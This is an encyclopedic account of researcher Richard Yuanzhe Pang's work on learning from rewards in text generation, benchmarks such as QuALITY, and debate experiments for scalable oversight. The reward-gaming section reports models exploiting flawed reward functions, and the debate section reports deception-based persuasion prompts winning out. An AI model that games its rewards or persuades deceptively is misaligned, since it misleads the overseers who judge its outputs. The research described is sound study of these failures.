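# Richard Yuanzhe Pang: a research career from Chicago and NYU to Meta

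## Career in outline, and first research in Chicago (2016–2019)

Richard Yuanzhe Pang is a researcher in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language. Most of Pang's work concerns programs that write text, particularly how to train them using a measure of their output's quality, rather than only examples of human writing.

Pang earned two bachelor's degrees at the University of Chicago, in mathematics and in computer science, and was a teaching assistant for calculus there by autumn 2016. Pang began a doctorate at New York University (NYU) in 2019 and defended it in June 2024, spending the summers of 2020 and 2021 at Google. From October 2022 to July 2024, Pang was also a visiting researcher, on and off, at FAIR, the Fundamental AI Research team of the technology company Meta. Pang then joined Meta full-time as a research scientist on the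 team that works on Llama, the company's family of language models. Pang's homepage gives most of these dates, but its text dates from 25 September 2024, so it does not cover any later job.

Pang's first research mentor was Kevin Gimpel, an assistant professor from 2015 to 2024 at the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago (TTIC), which Gimpel describes as a philanthropically endowed computer science institute on the University of Chicago campus. In the acknowledgments of the doctoral dissertation, *Learning from Rewards in Text Generation* (2024), Pang recalls weekly one-on-one meetings of at least an hour, when Pang was an undergraduate who had just taken machine learning courses. The passage ends by saying, roughly, that Pang has a career at all because of Gimpel. Pang dates the first major NLP project to 2017, while TTIC's *Graduated PhD students*, a list that also covers Gimpel's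 other student collaborators, dates the collaboration to 2018 and 2019.

### Some terms

A language model is a program trained to predict the next piece of text, which can therefore also write text: it predicts a piece, appends it, and predicts again. The standard way to build one is maximum likelihood training, in which developers adjust the model until it gives high probability to example texts written by people. For an input x (say, a German sentence) and an example output y (its English translation), the quantity to raise is

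log p(y | x) = the sum over positions t of log p(y_t | y_1, …, y_(t−1), x),

that is, the log-probability of each piece given the input and everything before it.

People who use a translator care about the quality of its translations, which is slightly different from their likelihood. A reward is a number that measures the quality of an output and is used as a training signal. It can come from human ratings or an automatic substitute. In the dissertation, Pang gives several reasons why outputs with high likelihood may not have high reward. The example texts may be noisy, or may reflect the tastes of the wrong people. Good examples may also cost too much to collect, even when outputs are easy to judge, as rating a poem takes less effort than writing one. Maximum likelihood training also pushes a model to cover every example in the data, although a translator needs only one good output per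 sentence.

Two more terms come up throughout Pang's career. Post-training follows a model's general training in text prediction and shapes how the model answers. Much of today's work with rewards is part of post-training. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks used to compare systems. Pang's first paper was about how to score systems, which is necessary for comparing them.

### Style transfer and its measurement

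Textual style transfer means rewriting a sentence to change one attribute while keeping its content, such as making a curt email polite or a hostile restaurant review friendly. Paired examples with the same content in both styles are scarce, so researchers often work from two unmatched sets of text, such as positive and negative reviews. The lack of pairs also makes evaluation difficult, because there are no reference answers to compare the output with.

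The usual workaround in 2018 was to train a classifier to tell the two styles apart, run it on the rewritten sentences, and report the share it assigned to the target style. Pang and Gimpel (2018), in *Unsupervised Evaluation Metrics and Learning Criteria for Non-Parallel Textual Transfer*, showed that this accuracy figure is misleading on its own. For example, a system meant to turn positive reviews into negative ones could return "the food was terrible" for every input. The classifier would label every output negative, so the system would score 100 percent despite being useless.

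Real systems behaved a little like this. Pang and Gimpel tracked an existing model, by Tianxiao Shen and colleagues, through its training. The model was given "the host that walked us to the table and left without a word" to rewrite as a positive sentence. After half a pass through the data, its output was "the food is the best and the food is the", and accuracy was 0.87, the highest of the three stages shown. Seven passes later, the output was "the host that walked through to the table and are quite perfect", which still mentioned the host, but accuracy had fallen to 0.58. Anyone who picked a model by accuracy alone would have picked the earlier version, even though its output had replaced the host with food.

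Pang and Gimpel added two measures. For meaning, they represented each sentence as an average of word vectors (lists of numbers that place words with similar uses close together), gave rarer words more weight, and took the cosine similarity between the original and the rewrite. For fluency they used perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts a text; lower usually means more natural. Neither measure needs a reference answer. They then combined all three into one score, the cube root of a product:

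(accuracy − 63) × (similarity − 71) × (the smaller of 97 − perplexity and perplexity + 37).

Accuracy and similarity are on a scale of 0 to 100, and any negative factor counts as zero. The last factor is highest at a perplexity of 30 and falls on either side, because abnormally low perplexity tends to come from meaningless strings of common words. Pang and Gimpel fitted the four constants to human choices between pairs of rewrites, and they expected other users to want other trade-offs. On restaurant and business reviews from the website Yelp, Shen's model had accuracy 81.8, similarity 71.9 and perplexity 37.3. These give factors of 18.8, 0.9 and 59.7, and a score of 10.0. Pang and Gimpel's fullest model had the same accuracy but similarity 80.5 and perplexity 29.0, so it scored 22.8.

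That fuller model came from new training losses (a loss is a quantity that training tries to make small), which Pang and Gimpel designed to match the new measures:

- A cyclic consistency loss transfers a sentence to the other style and back again, and penalises the model when the original does not return. This did more for meaning than anything else they tried.
- A paraphrase loss trains the model on 90,000 pairs of sentences that say the same thing. It helped when used alone, and gave mixed results in combination with the others.
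- A language modelling loss pulls the output towards what a language model of the target style would predict. It improved fluency, sometimes at a slight cost in meaning.

They also added a second pair of discriminators. These networks learn to tell real sentences in a style from transferred ones, which trains the transfer model to produce sentences more like the real ones.

Yelp is a relatively easy test because its positive and negative reviews discuss the same things in mostly the same words. Pang and Gimpel therefore built a second dataset, with about 156,000 training sentences from Charles Dickens and 165,000 from modern fiction, and replaced names and places with tags. Results were weaker on this dataset. With the fullest model, similarity rose from 0.728 to 0.768, but perplexity more than doubled, from 22.3 to 49.0.

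The measures mostly agreed with human judgments. The classifier matched human judgments of style on 94 percent of the Yelp sentences and 84 percent of the literary ones. Rank correlations with human ratings were 0.79 and 0.75 for meaning, and 0.81 and 0.67 for fluency. The combined score agreed with human preference on 258 of 300 pairs, or 86 percent. Pang and Gimpel had also used 300 pairs to fit the constants, and if these were the same pairs, the 86 percent figure overstates the agreement. The direct comparison of models is stronger evidence. On Yelp, annotators said the fullest model kept the meaning better than Shen's in 54.5 percent of cases, and the reverse in 2.5 percent.

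Pang was the first of the two authors and did the work as a Chicago student visiting TTIC. In the dissertation, Pang credits this project, which involved every stage of research, for the confidence to work independently. Mir, Felbo and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Style Transfer for Text*, arrived at the same three aspects at about the same time, also with Yelp data. They removed style words before comparing meaning, a step that Pang and Gimpel thought would fail on data like the Dickens set.

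### The case against the task itself

Pang developed that disagreement into a single-author opinion piece, *The Daunting Task of Real-World Textual Style Transfer Auto-Evaluation* (Pang, 2019). He objected that researchers were using an "operational" definition of style, which counts any difference between two sets of texts as style. Under that definition, the word "Oliver" is a mark of Dickens's style because it appears so often in *Oliver Twist*.

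Pang's invented example is the sentence "Oliver deemed the gathering in York a great success." A person asked to modernise it might write "Oliver thought the gathering was successful." Pang predicts that a simple system trained on the two piles of text would more likely produce "Karl enjoyed the party in LA." This output would satisfy the operational definition, but it would be useless for the purposes Pang lists for style transfer, such as helping people write, hiding an author's identity, and adjusting a text's difficulty for schoolchildren.

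This problem also affects the measures, including Pang's own. A classifier that has learned to associate "Oliver" with Dickens will penalize a rewrite for correctly keeping the name. A language model of modern fiction will assign high perplexity to a faithful sentence about English farms. Removing the words that best separate the two sets of text before checking meaning, as Mir and colleagues did, also removes the names and farms, so the check no longer covers them.

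Another option was to pay people to write reference answers and score systems by how much their output overlapped with these. Researchers did this for 1,000 Yelp sentences, using BLEU, a standard measure of word overlap from machine translation. Pang reports that the best transfer model in the comparison scored 22.5, lower than the 31.4 scored by returning the input unchanged.

Pang proposes modest fixes but doesn't test them in the piece. Developers could replace names with tags before the transfer and restore them afterwards. They could also mask content words specific to one corpus before training the classifier and the language model. For the combined score, Pang recommends collecting new human preferences for each dataset rather than looking for one universal formula. The diagnosis is more convincing than the fixes, which mostly depend on already being able to tell content words from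 style words, something Pang concedes is the hard part.

### Learning from another model's score

The other Chicago project, with Gimpel and Lifu Tu, then a doctoral student at TTIC, concerned the speed of machine translation. A standard neural translation model is autoregressive, meaning that it generates one word at a time, each conditioned on the words before it. A non-autoregressive model predicts all the words at once, which is faster but often produces worse translations because it predicts each word without reference to the others. The common remedy was distillation, in which the fast model learns to copy the slow model's translations of the training sentences.

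In *ENGINE*, Tu, Pang and colleagues (2020) instead train the fast model using the slow model's scores. They define the energy of a translation as E(x, y) = −log p(y | x), where p is the probability under the slow model, so likelier translations have lower energy. The fast model, which they call an inference network, takes a source sentence and produces a probability distribution over the vocabulary for every position. The slow model, already trained and kept fixed, computes the energy of that output, and training adjusts the fast model to lower it. A distilled corpus contains only the slow model's final outputs, whereas the energy scores whatever the fast model produces, and its negative is in effect a reward.

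This kind of training requires calculating how a tiny change in the output would change the energy, but words can't be changed by tiny amounts. Tu and colleagues tried five workarounds at each of the two places where the fast model's output enters the calculation. They chose to feed the slow model the full probability distributions as context. For the scoring step, they picked the single most probable word but computed the adjustments as if that choice had been smooth.

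They tested ENGINE on two standard translation datasets. The figures are BLEU scores, this time against human translations, and higher is better.

| System | German to English | Romanian to English |
|---|---|---|
| Best earlier fast model in the comparison | 28.25 | 31.7 |
| ENGINE | 31.99 | 33.16 |
| Slow model, taking the likeliest word each time | 33.00 | 33.33 |
| Slow model, with a wider search | 34.11 | 34.07 |

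ENGINE was the best purely non-autoregressive system on both datasets, and on Romanian it came within 0.2 points of the slow model's simpler mode. It also beat distillation when the researchers kept the fast network's design the same. Its lead was largest when the models produced their output in a single pass. With ten rounds of revision, an earlier fast model roughly matched it on German (33.39 against 33.17) but stayed behind on Romanian. Pang was the second of four authors and did part of the work in Chicago before the paper appeared in 2020.

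In ENGINE the energy function is fixed in advance. Tu, Pang and Gimpel (2019), in *Improving Joint Training of Inference Networks and Structured Prediction Energy Networks*, took on the harder case of training the energy function and the inference network together. They used simpler tasks, labelling parts of speech in tweets and finding names in news text. During training, the inference network searches for wrong labellings that have low energy, and the energy function then changes to give the correct labelling a lower energy than those. The two steps alternate, and earlier versions of this procedure were unstable.

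Tu and colleagues traced much of the instability to cutting the loss off at zero. A barely trained inference network can produce labellings so bad that the loss is already zero, so the network gets no signal and never improves. Without an auxiliary loss, accuracy on the tweets was 13.9 percent with the cut-off and 87.9 percent without it. The same network had also been used to find plausible errors during training and the best labelling afterwards, so they trained two linked networks instead. That brought accuracy to 89.8 percent, compared with 89.4 for the earlier method and 88.8 for an ordinary tagger with no energy function. The gain in accuracy is small for such a complex method, and the better argument for the paper is that training now worked without the extra terms it had previously needed.

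## Doctoral research at NYU on learning from rewards (2019–2024)

Pang was the first doctoral student of He He, who arrived at NYU the same year Pang did. Kyunghyun Cho, another NYU professor, co-advised Pang. Pang describes their different styles in the dissertation's acknowledgments. He He offered sharp comments but no orders or deadlines, and taught Pang to ask, before starting a project, whether even its best outcome would be useful. Cho would stop partway through an explanation and tell Pang to repeat the past ten minutes, or to define a term Pang had just nodded at, and Pang soon learned to admit to not knowing things.

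At the defence, Pang's committee consisted of both advisors, Jason Weston of Meta, Mengye Ren of NYU and Ankur Parikh of Google DeepMind.

### Why good rewards are hard to find

In the dissertation's introduction, Pang lists three difficulties in finding a good reward for training. A reward may be too expensive, for instance when people have to rate every output. It may give too little guidance, because it arrives only at the end of a long text or is zero for nearly every attempt. The model may also find an unintended way to score well, which is called reward gaming. The dissertation deals with cost and guidance, and Pang studied reward gaming in a separate paper. Two of the dissertation's four main chapters, on chatbots and on reasoning, come from work with Weston at Meta. The other two, on translation and on a training method called GOLD, come from NYU.

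The translation chapter concerns decoding, the procedure that turns a model's probabilities into text. One accurate but slow method is to generate many candidate translations and rank them by combining two scores: how probable the translation is given the source sentence, and how probable the source sentence is given the translation. Pang, He He and Cho wanted a model that would produce equally good translations in one quick pass, and used the combined score as its reward. They tried three ways to train it. In the first, the model learned to copy the translations picked by the slow method. The other two, imitation learning and Q learning (which estimates the future reward of each possible next word), tried to maximize the reward directly.

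None of the three new models matched the slow procedure's reward, but their translations were about as good by standard quality measures and were produced 10 to 100 times faster. Imitation learning did best, while Q learning tended to produce repetitive text on the longest sentences.

Pang had also worked on decoding with Cho earlier, as fourth of five authors on a 2020 paper led by Sean Welleck and Ilia Kulikov. The paper was about decoding procedures that can cause a recurrent language model to generate text endlessly.

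### GOLD: learning from human examples only

GOLD stands for "generation by off-policy learning from demonstrations". Pang and He (2020), in *Text Generation by Learning from Demonstrations*, start by comparing what training maximizes with what users want:

- Training: the average of log p_model(y | x), over texts y written by people.
- Evaluation: the average of log p_human(y | x), over texts y written by the model.

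Here p_human(y | x) is the probability that a person would have written y, used as a general measure of quality. Training therefore favours recall, because it pushes the model to cover every human text, while evaluation favours precision, because it penalizes only the bad texts the model writes.

A second mismatch is called exposure bias. During training, the model predicts each token (a word or part of a word) from the human-written text before it. When it generates text, it has to continue its own writing, so an early mistake can lead to more.

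Reinforcement learning (RL), which is training by trial and error with a reward, might address both problems. The model writes texts, a reward function scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. But most possible sequences of words are gibberish with a reward near zero, and a model can get stuck producing them. Pang and He therefore used offline RL, in which the model learns only from a fixed set of human examples, not from its own samples. They argued that this loses little because, although trial and error could find good texts that differ from the human ones, nobody had a reward function reliable enough to identify them.

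The RL objective is an average over texts the model generates, but the fixed examples were written by people. Importance weighting corrects for this mismatch by multiplying each example's contribution by the text's probability under the model, divided by its probability under the source that produced it. Texts that the model would often write then count for more.

The exact weight at position t is a product of such ratios for every token up to t. Pang and He found training with these products slow and sensitive to its settings, so they kept only the ratio for the current token. They also treated all training examples as equally likely, which makes the denominator a constant that can be dropped. What remains is the model's own probability for the current token. The gradients, which give the direction in which training moves the model, are then:

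- Maximum likelihood: the sum, over all examples and positions, of ∇ log p(y_t | …).
- GOLD: the same sum, with each term multiplied by p(y_t | …) × Q_t.

Q_t is the return, meaning the reward collected from position t onwards.

Suppose the model is training on two human translations. It gives the next word of one, "success", a probability of 0.6, and the next word of the other, "triumph", a probability of 0.02. Maximum likelihood gives both terms a weight of 1. If both returns are 1, GOLD gives them weights of 0.6 and 0.02, a thirtyfold difference.

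The gradients also differ. With maximum likelihood and a standard output layer, the gradient on the correct word's score is 1 − p, which is 0.4 for "success" and 0.98 for "triumph", so the unlikely word gets more than twice as much. With GOLD, the gradients are 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and 0.02 × 0.98 ≈ 0.02, so the likely word gets twelve times as much. Pang and He reduced this gap by setting a minimum weight, usually 0.1, which would raise the gradient for "triumph" to about 0.1.

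Since p × ∇ log p = ∇p, GOLD with equal returns and no minimum weight raises the sum of the probabilities of the human tokens, while maximum likelihood raises the sum of their logarithms. A logarithm falls without limit as p approaches zero, so one bizarre example can greatly lower the maximum likelihood objective, but it can lower GOLD's by at most 1 per token. This limit helps if the example is noise but hurts if "triumph" was the better word.

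Pang and He tried three rewards, two of which use an ordinary model already trained by maximum likelihood:

- GOLD-δ gives every complete human text a reward of 1 and everything else 0.
- GOLD-p gives each token its log-probability under the ordinary model. Adding logarithms amounts to multiplying probabilities, so one very unlikely token spoils the return.
- GOLD-s gives each token its plain probability under the ordinary model, so a text can recover from one odd word.

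Training starts from the ordinary model. A copy of the model, refreshed every thousand steps or more, supplies the weights so that they don't change constantly. The returns for GOLD-p and GOLD-s extend only five tokens ahead.

### What GOLD achieved

The tasks were to write a question answered by a given phrase in a passage, summarize news articles in two styles, and translate German into English. Higher scores are better on all of them. ROUGE-2, the measure for summaries, counts pairs of adjacent words shared with a human summary.

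| Task and network | Measure | Maximum likelihood | GOLD-s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, older network | BLEU | 14.23 | 16.10 |
| CNN/Daily Mail summaries, older network | ROUGE-2 | 17.10 | 17.81 |
| Questions, BART | BLEU | 20.68 | 21.98 |
| CNN/Daily Mail summaries, BART | ROUGE-2 | 21.28 | 22.09 |
| One-sentence BBC summaries (XSum), BART | ROUGE-2 | 22.08 | 22.58 |
| German to English, transformer | BLEU | 34.64 | 35.45 |

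BART is a pretrained network with 406 million parameters. The gains are consistent but mostly modest, and larger for question writing. GOLD-δ helped less in the tests with older networks, scoring 14.96 on questions and 17.16 on summaries. For comparison, Pang and He also trained the older question-writing network with ordinary RL, using BLEU as the reward. It scored only 14.55, even though BLEU was also the test measure.

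Human judges compared 200 pairs of BART outputs per task. They preferred GOLD to maximum likelihood by 38 to 28.5 percent on questions, 37.5 to 24.5 on CNN/Daily Mail and 35 to 21.5 on XSum, and rated the rest as ties. The lead on questions, 76 wins to 57, could be chance. The leads on summaries are less likely to be chance, but those judges saw only a human summary for comparison, not the article.

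Other measurements fit the precision and recall account. With GOLD, the older question-writing network's perplexity on unseen human text rose from 29 to 158, a terrible result by the usual standard, but its questions got better. The GOLD model was nearly certain about most tokens and very wrong about a few. It also depended less on careful decoding. When Pang and He picked each token at random from the 20 most likely, instead of always taking the most likely one, BLEU on development data fell from 14.13 to 10.08 for maximum likelihood but only from 16.06 to 15.38 for GOLD-s.

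GOLD also improved long outputs. From a passage about a 1755 military expedition with George Washington as an aide, the ordinary model produced "what was the name of the aid of george washington university?", while GOLD produced a question about who had led the troops. Across 736 generated questions, human ratings of the ordinary model's output dropped once questions passed 14 words, while ratings of GOLD's stayed fairly level. Pang and He credit this to reduced exposure bias, arguing that GOLD trains on the model's own distribution of beginnings. Their explanation is less well supported than the measured result, because the shortened weight ignores all earlier tokens and the beginnings in training are therefore still those written by humans.

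### A correction, and a cost in variety

In June 2022 Pang posted a note correcting the paper's description of its objective. GOLD maximizes the expected reward of training examples only, not expected reward in general. The dissertation includes the derivation. Importance weighting can replace sampling from the model only if the source of the examples gives some probability to every text the model might write. Pang had set that probability to 1/N for each of the N training examples and to zero for everything else. The corrected objective therefore multiplies each text's reward by that probability, so a good translation missing from the data adds nothing to the total. This changes little for GOLD-δ, whose reward was already zero outside the data. It narrows the claim for the other two versions but does not change the algorithm or its scores.

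The method can also reduce the variety of outputs. Pang and He accepted that GOLD might not offer several good outputs for one input, but argued that one is enough for translation or summaries, though not for creative writing. They found little loss of vocabulary on XSum, where GOLD used 18,846 different words, compared with 19,071 for maximum likelihood. However, *Tailoring Language Generation Models under Total Variation Distance* (2023) reports that GOLD had the highest repetition rate and the lowest diversity in one comparison, and explains that GOLD does badly when the data contain many different answers to the same input.

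### Use in AlphaCode

Programming contest problems also have many correct answers, and AlphaCode, a Google DeepMind system for solving them, was trained on problems with hundreds of correct solutions each. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) explains that the system used GOLD because maximum likelihood puts some weight on every solution, while AlphaCode needs to find only one.

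The developers used GOLD-δ with a gentler weight, the larger of √p and 0.05, so a token with probability 0.02 keeps a weight of 0.14. They measured GOLD's contribution by adding one technique at a time to a model with a billion parameters and allowing ten submissions per problem. When the model wrote 1,000 candidate programs, GOLD raised the share of problems solved from 10.6 to 12.4 percent. With a million candidates, it raised the share from 23.2 to 24.2 percent, and the confidence intervals overlapped. It makes sense that the gain shrank, because each program doesn't need to be as good when there are a million of them.

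Google DeepMind used GOLD as the training objective in both rounds of fine-tuning for AlphaCode 2, according to its *AlphaCode 2 Technical Report* (2023). AlphaCode 2 solved 43 percent of 77 contest problems, compared with 25 percent for the original AlphaCode, and ranked above an estimated 85 percent of human entrants. It is unknown how much GOLD contributed, because the developers published no comparison with another objective. They called the switch to Gemini, Google's newer language model, key to the result. In the dissertation, Pang also mentions that other groups used GOLD for image captioning and for training a seven-billion-parameter assistant to be helpful and harmless.

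### Work with Google, and reward gaming

Pang published several papers with researchers at Google, though Pang's homepage doesn't link any of them to the two summers Pang spent there. *AgreeSum* (2021), with Adam Lelkes, Vinh Tran and Cong Yu, introduced the task of summarizing a group of articles using only information that all of them support. *Token Dropping for Efficient BERT Pretraining* (2022), with Le Hou and others, aimed to reduce the computation needed to train BERT, a Google language model. Pang also worked with Thibault Sellam and Ankur Parikh of Google and Vishakh Padmakumar and He He of NYU to study the difficulty that the dissertation does not address.

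GOLD applies its reward only to texts that people wrote. In the more common approach, researchers collect human judgments of outputs, train a reward function to predict them, and use RL to train a model on the predictions. The model's writing changes as it learns, so the reward function soon scores texts unlike those it was trained on. In *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*, Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022) describe three ways this goes wrong and demonstrate each with Sudoku puzzles.

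Sudoku is a convenient stand-in for text because a program can check every answer. A solved grid becomes a string of 81 digits. The model receives the first 36 to 80 digits and has to write the rest. The reward is a classifier's estimate of the probability that the finished grid is valid.

**Errors in the human judgments.** The researchers trained the classifier on a million grids, half of them labelled valid. Of the grids labelled valid, 500 were actually invalid. All 500 ended in 7, and no other grid did. The classifier was right on 99.3 percent of test grids, but when given 1,000 new invalid grids ending in 7, it accepted them all. An ordinary model trained on the half labelled valid, errors included, completed 74.7 percent of puzzles correctly. Although only one example in 2,000 had been mislabelled, about 85 percent of outputs after RL ended in 7. The average reward passed 0.8, but fewer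 than 15 percent of the grids were valid.

**Misleading patterns in correct judgments.** In a second dataset, every label was right, but nearly all the invalid grids happened to repeat a digit among their last nine. Checking those nine digits for repeats therefore worked almost as well as checking the whole grid, and the classifier scored 99.9 percent. Early in RL training, most of the model's outputs avoided such repeats and earned an average reward of about 0.98, although nearly 93 percent of them were invalid.

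The same thing happened in translation from Chinese to English. Experts had marked the errors in a set of translations, and the researchers trained a reward function to predict whether each token was error-free. Ellipses were almost never marked as errors, so they earned high rewards, and eventually more than three quarters of the model's translations contained one. BLEU never exceeded 21.0, compared with 23.1 before RL. In another run, the model favoured the word "conduct" and produced phrases such as "have been able to conduct the evidence".

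In the last Sudoku test, every grid in the classifier's training data ended in 1. The classifier wrongly accepted 1 of 1,000 invalid grids ending in 1, but 659 of 1,000 ending in other digits, which it had never seen in training. RL again drove the reward above 0.8, but fewer than 10 percent of outputs were valid.

In a real example from AgreeSum, the shortest summary in the human judgments had seven tokens. When the researchers rewarded a summarizer for faithfulness to the articles, over 90 percent of its summaries shrank to two tokens or fewer, too short to say much that could be false. In a German translation test, the reward was BLEURT, a quality measure trained on expert ratings. The average score rose from 63.9 to 65.5, but translations of long sentences became more and more repetitive. Such repetition was so rare in BLEURT's training data that BLEURT did not penalize it.

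Pang and colleagues claim only that these experiments show reward gaming can happen in text generation, and they don't estimate how often it does. The Sudoku models had only 43,000 parameters, and the researchers chose settings that gave the highest reward because they wanted to show the effect. Larger models may not avoid the problem, though, since the researchers cite work on games and simulations in which Alexander Pan and colleagues found that more capable agents were better at exploiting a faulty reward. The most useful practical lesson is that a reward function's test accuracy is a poor guide to whether it is safe to train on, as that accuracy was above 96 percent in all three Sudoku cases.

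### Possible remedies

The usual safeguard keeps the model close to an ordinary one by maximizing

reward − β × (log p_model(y | x) − log p_ordinary(y | x)).

A larger β penalizes drift from the ordinary model more heavily. All the experiments above included this penalty, and in the BLEURT test even large values of β did not stop the repetition. Pang and colleagues add that β is hard to choose, and that the ordinary model may be a poor anchor if good examples are scarce.

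They discuss several alternatives without testing them. A second network could learn to distinguish the model's texts from human ones, and training could penalize those it identifies as the model's. Developers could write principles for the model to follow when the human judges are unrepresentative. They could also avoid fresh samples altogether, as GOLD does. The narrowness that Pang had conceded in June 2022 is therefore also a protection, because training can't reward strange outputs that it never scores.

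In their view, the remedy with the best record is to keep collecting human judgments of the model's latest outputs and retraining the reward function on them, which corrects errors as the model begins to exploit them. This is expensive, especially where the judges have to be professional translators, and it works only as long as people can tell good outputs from bad.

The dissertation's closing chapter addresses that last condition. Pang suggests using language models as judges, the idea behind later work at Meta, but notes evidence that they are often poor critics. Pang also suggests combining people and models. In one translation study that Pang cites, a model marked likely errors before human annotators reviewed them, which halved the annotators' time and gave more accurate results than either produced alone. Pang also favours debate, in which two models argue for different answers and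 a non-expert decides between them.

Testing such schemes requires tasks on which language models do somewhat better than non-experts, and human experts do far better than both. Researchers can then see whether a non-expert working with a model gets close to the experts. Pang found natural tasks of this kind difficult and expensive to build, and had by then helped to make two datasets for the purpose.

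## Benchmarks and a survey with Samuel Bowman's group (2020–2023)

The two datasets are QuALITY, a reading test, and GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. Pang worked on both with Samuel Bowman of NYU, who by 2023 was also at the AI company Anthropic. Pang lists six papers with Bowman. The first two were a 2020 study of when it helps to train a model on one task before another and a 2021 statistical comparison of existing test sets, and Pang was a middle author on both. QuALITY, at the end of 2021, was the first that Pang led.

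### A reading test that resists skimming

In 2021, most reading tests for language models used short passages. Those in RACE, a large collection of school exam questions, averaged 322 tokens. Longer tests existed, but a system could often pass them by finding one relevant excerpt. The most established long test, NarrativeQA, used whole books and film scripts, but its question writers worked from summaries, and more than 60 percent of their questions were "what" or "who" questions. Many of the works were also famous, so a model's training data might have included discussions of them.

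Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021), in *QuALITY*, wanted questions that require understanding of a whole text. They hired 22 freelance writers, most with degrees or professional experience in literature or teaching. The texts were mostly science fiction stories from Project Gutenberg, an online library of free books, plus magazine articles and other non-fiction. Each writer read a full text and then wrote ten questions about it, with four possible answers each. Other people checked every question in two ways:

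- With a time limit: five people saw the question and its options first. They then had 40 seconds to skim or search the text, and 5 more to choose an answer.
- Without a time limit: three or five people read the whole text, answered the question, and judged whether it had a single best answer.

The researchers kept a question if a majority agreed on the answer and most of the untimed readers found it clear. They labelled it hard if most of the timed readers got it wrong. Writers earned bonuses for hard questions, which encouraged them to write ones that a keyword search couldn't answer. Many questions ask for an interpretation, such as "How do you think Meredith feels about the rest of the crew?"

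The finished dataset has 6,737 questions about 381 texts, which average 5,159 tokens. About half the questions, 3,360, are hard. Pang co-led the work with Alicia Parrish and Nitish Joshi, helped design the collection procedure and the annotators' interface, and managed the project with Parrish. Jason Phang and Angelica Chen ran the models.

The time limit was better at identifying questions whose answers are hard to look up than questions that need the whole text. Untimed readers rated how much of the text each question required. For hard questions, 26.1 percent of the ratings were "at least a third" or higher, compared with 21.7 percent for easy ones. The raters often disagreed, but the small difference suggests that many hard questions depend on a paragraph or two that a hurried reader can't find.

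Most of the best models of the time could process only a few hundred words, so the researchers added a search step that selected about 300 words related to the question. The best system scored 55.4 percent, while human readers scored 93.5 percent overall and 89.1 percent on the hard half. The same model scored 43.3 percent when it saw only the questions and options, well above the 25 percent expected from guessing, so seeing parts of the text added only 12 points.

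The latest entry on NYU MLL's official *QuALITY* leaderboard is from September 2024. That system, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, scored 83.1 percent overall and 77.3 percent on the hard half. No entry has reached the human score, but the list predates every current model, so it probably understates what models can now do.

Bowman's group also used many of the same stories for a summarization dataset, *SQuALITY*. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2022) hired 18 writers to summarize stories from scratch, because existing datasets often relied on noisy text from websites. Four writers each answered five questions about a story, always including one about the plot, and then ranked one another's answers for bonus payments. The first version had 100 stories and 2,000 summaries, which cost about $6 each. Models wrote significantly worse summaries than people did, and automatic measures such as ROUGE correlated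 very poorly with human judgments of quality. Pang was the second of five authors.

### Debates about stories the judge cannot read

Debate, which Pang favours in the dissertation, is one proposal for supervising AI systems on tasks that the supervisor cannot easily check, a problem known as scalable oversight. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed it in 2018 and argued that it would reward honesty as long as lying is harder than refuting a lie. Testing this requires questions that a judge can't answer alone but whose answers the researchers know. QuALITY provides such questions if the researchers hide the story from the judge. Pang's publication list has no debate paper, so the experiments below are other people's work, though Bowman took part in several.

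The first results from Bowman's group were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues showed people one argument for a right answer and one for a wrong answer. The arguments did not make people who hadn't read the text more accurate. Much the same team added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), but that didn't help either.

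Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, had more success with longer debates and better debaters. Of their 19 participants, 12 were undergraduates on NYU's debate team. For each hard QuALITY question, two debaters read the story and defended different answers, one of them right. The judge saw only their arguments and short quotations that the software had verified. After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer and decided whether to continue. The judge's score was

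log₂(p) − 0.05 × t,

where p is the final probability given to the right answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. This rewards honest probabilities and discourages long debates.

For comparison, the researchers ran "consultancies", in which the judge questioned a single expert who had a 50 percent chance of defending the wrong answer. They also ran both formats with GPT-4 in place of the human experts. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) later repeated the comparison with a newer model, GPT-4 Turbo, in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. They generated 16 versions of each argument and used the one a model rated most persuasive. The table gives the percentage of questions that judges got right.

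| Study | Experts | Judges | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | 74 | 84 |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | 80 | 78 |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | People | 78 | 88 |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | Models | 54 | 76 |

The gap between 74 and 84 percent is barely statistically significant (p = 0.04). Michael and colleagues also introduced consultancies partway through the project, and the mix of participants changed over time. But the judges' scores also support debate. A judge who says 50 percent and stops immediately scores −1. The average was −0.89 in human debates but between −1.16 and −1.24 in the other three settings, where judges would have scored higher on average by stopping immediately at 50 percent.

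GPT-4 did about equally well in both formats, partly because it was bad at arguing for wrong answers. GPT-4 consultants defending a wrong answer fooled judges 13 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for human consultants. When a GPT-4 consultant defended the right answer, judges were right only 74 percent of the time. The results of Khan and colleagues also suggest that debate works better than consultancy when the experts are skilled, since more persuasive consultants made judges less accurate, while more persuasive debaters made them more accurate.

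Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, used QuALITY to compare two goals for training debaters. They wrote 35 prompts, each describing a way to argue, in seven families such as rationality, authority and emotional appeal. Copies of one model debated using these prompts. The researchers discarded the worst half of the prompts, had a model write variations on the rest, and repeated this for 20 generations. In one version, a prompt scored well if the debater using it persuaded the judge, whether or not the debater's answer was right. In the other, pairs of prompts scored well if the judge reached the right answer.

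Selecting for persuasion worked at least as well on new questions. In the best case, the drop in accuracy from training questions to new ones was 13.94 percent smaller, though some runs used as few as three training questions. In one run that selected for persuasion, prompts based on deception overtook those based on rationality in the last two generations, which is a reason to check that persuasion and truth stay aligned as debaters improve.

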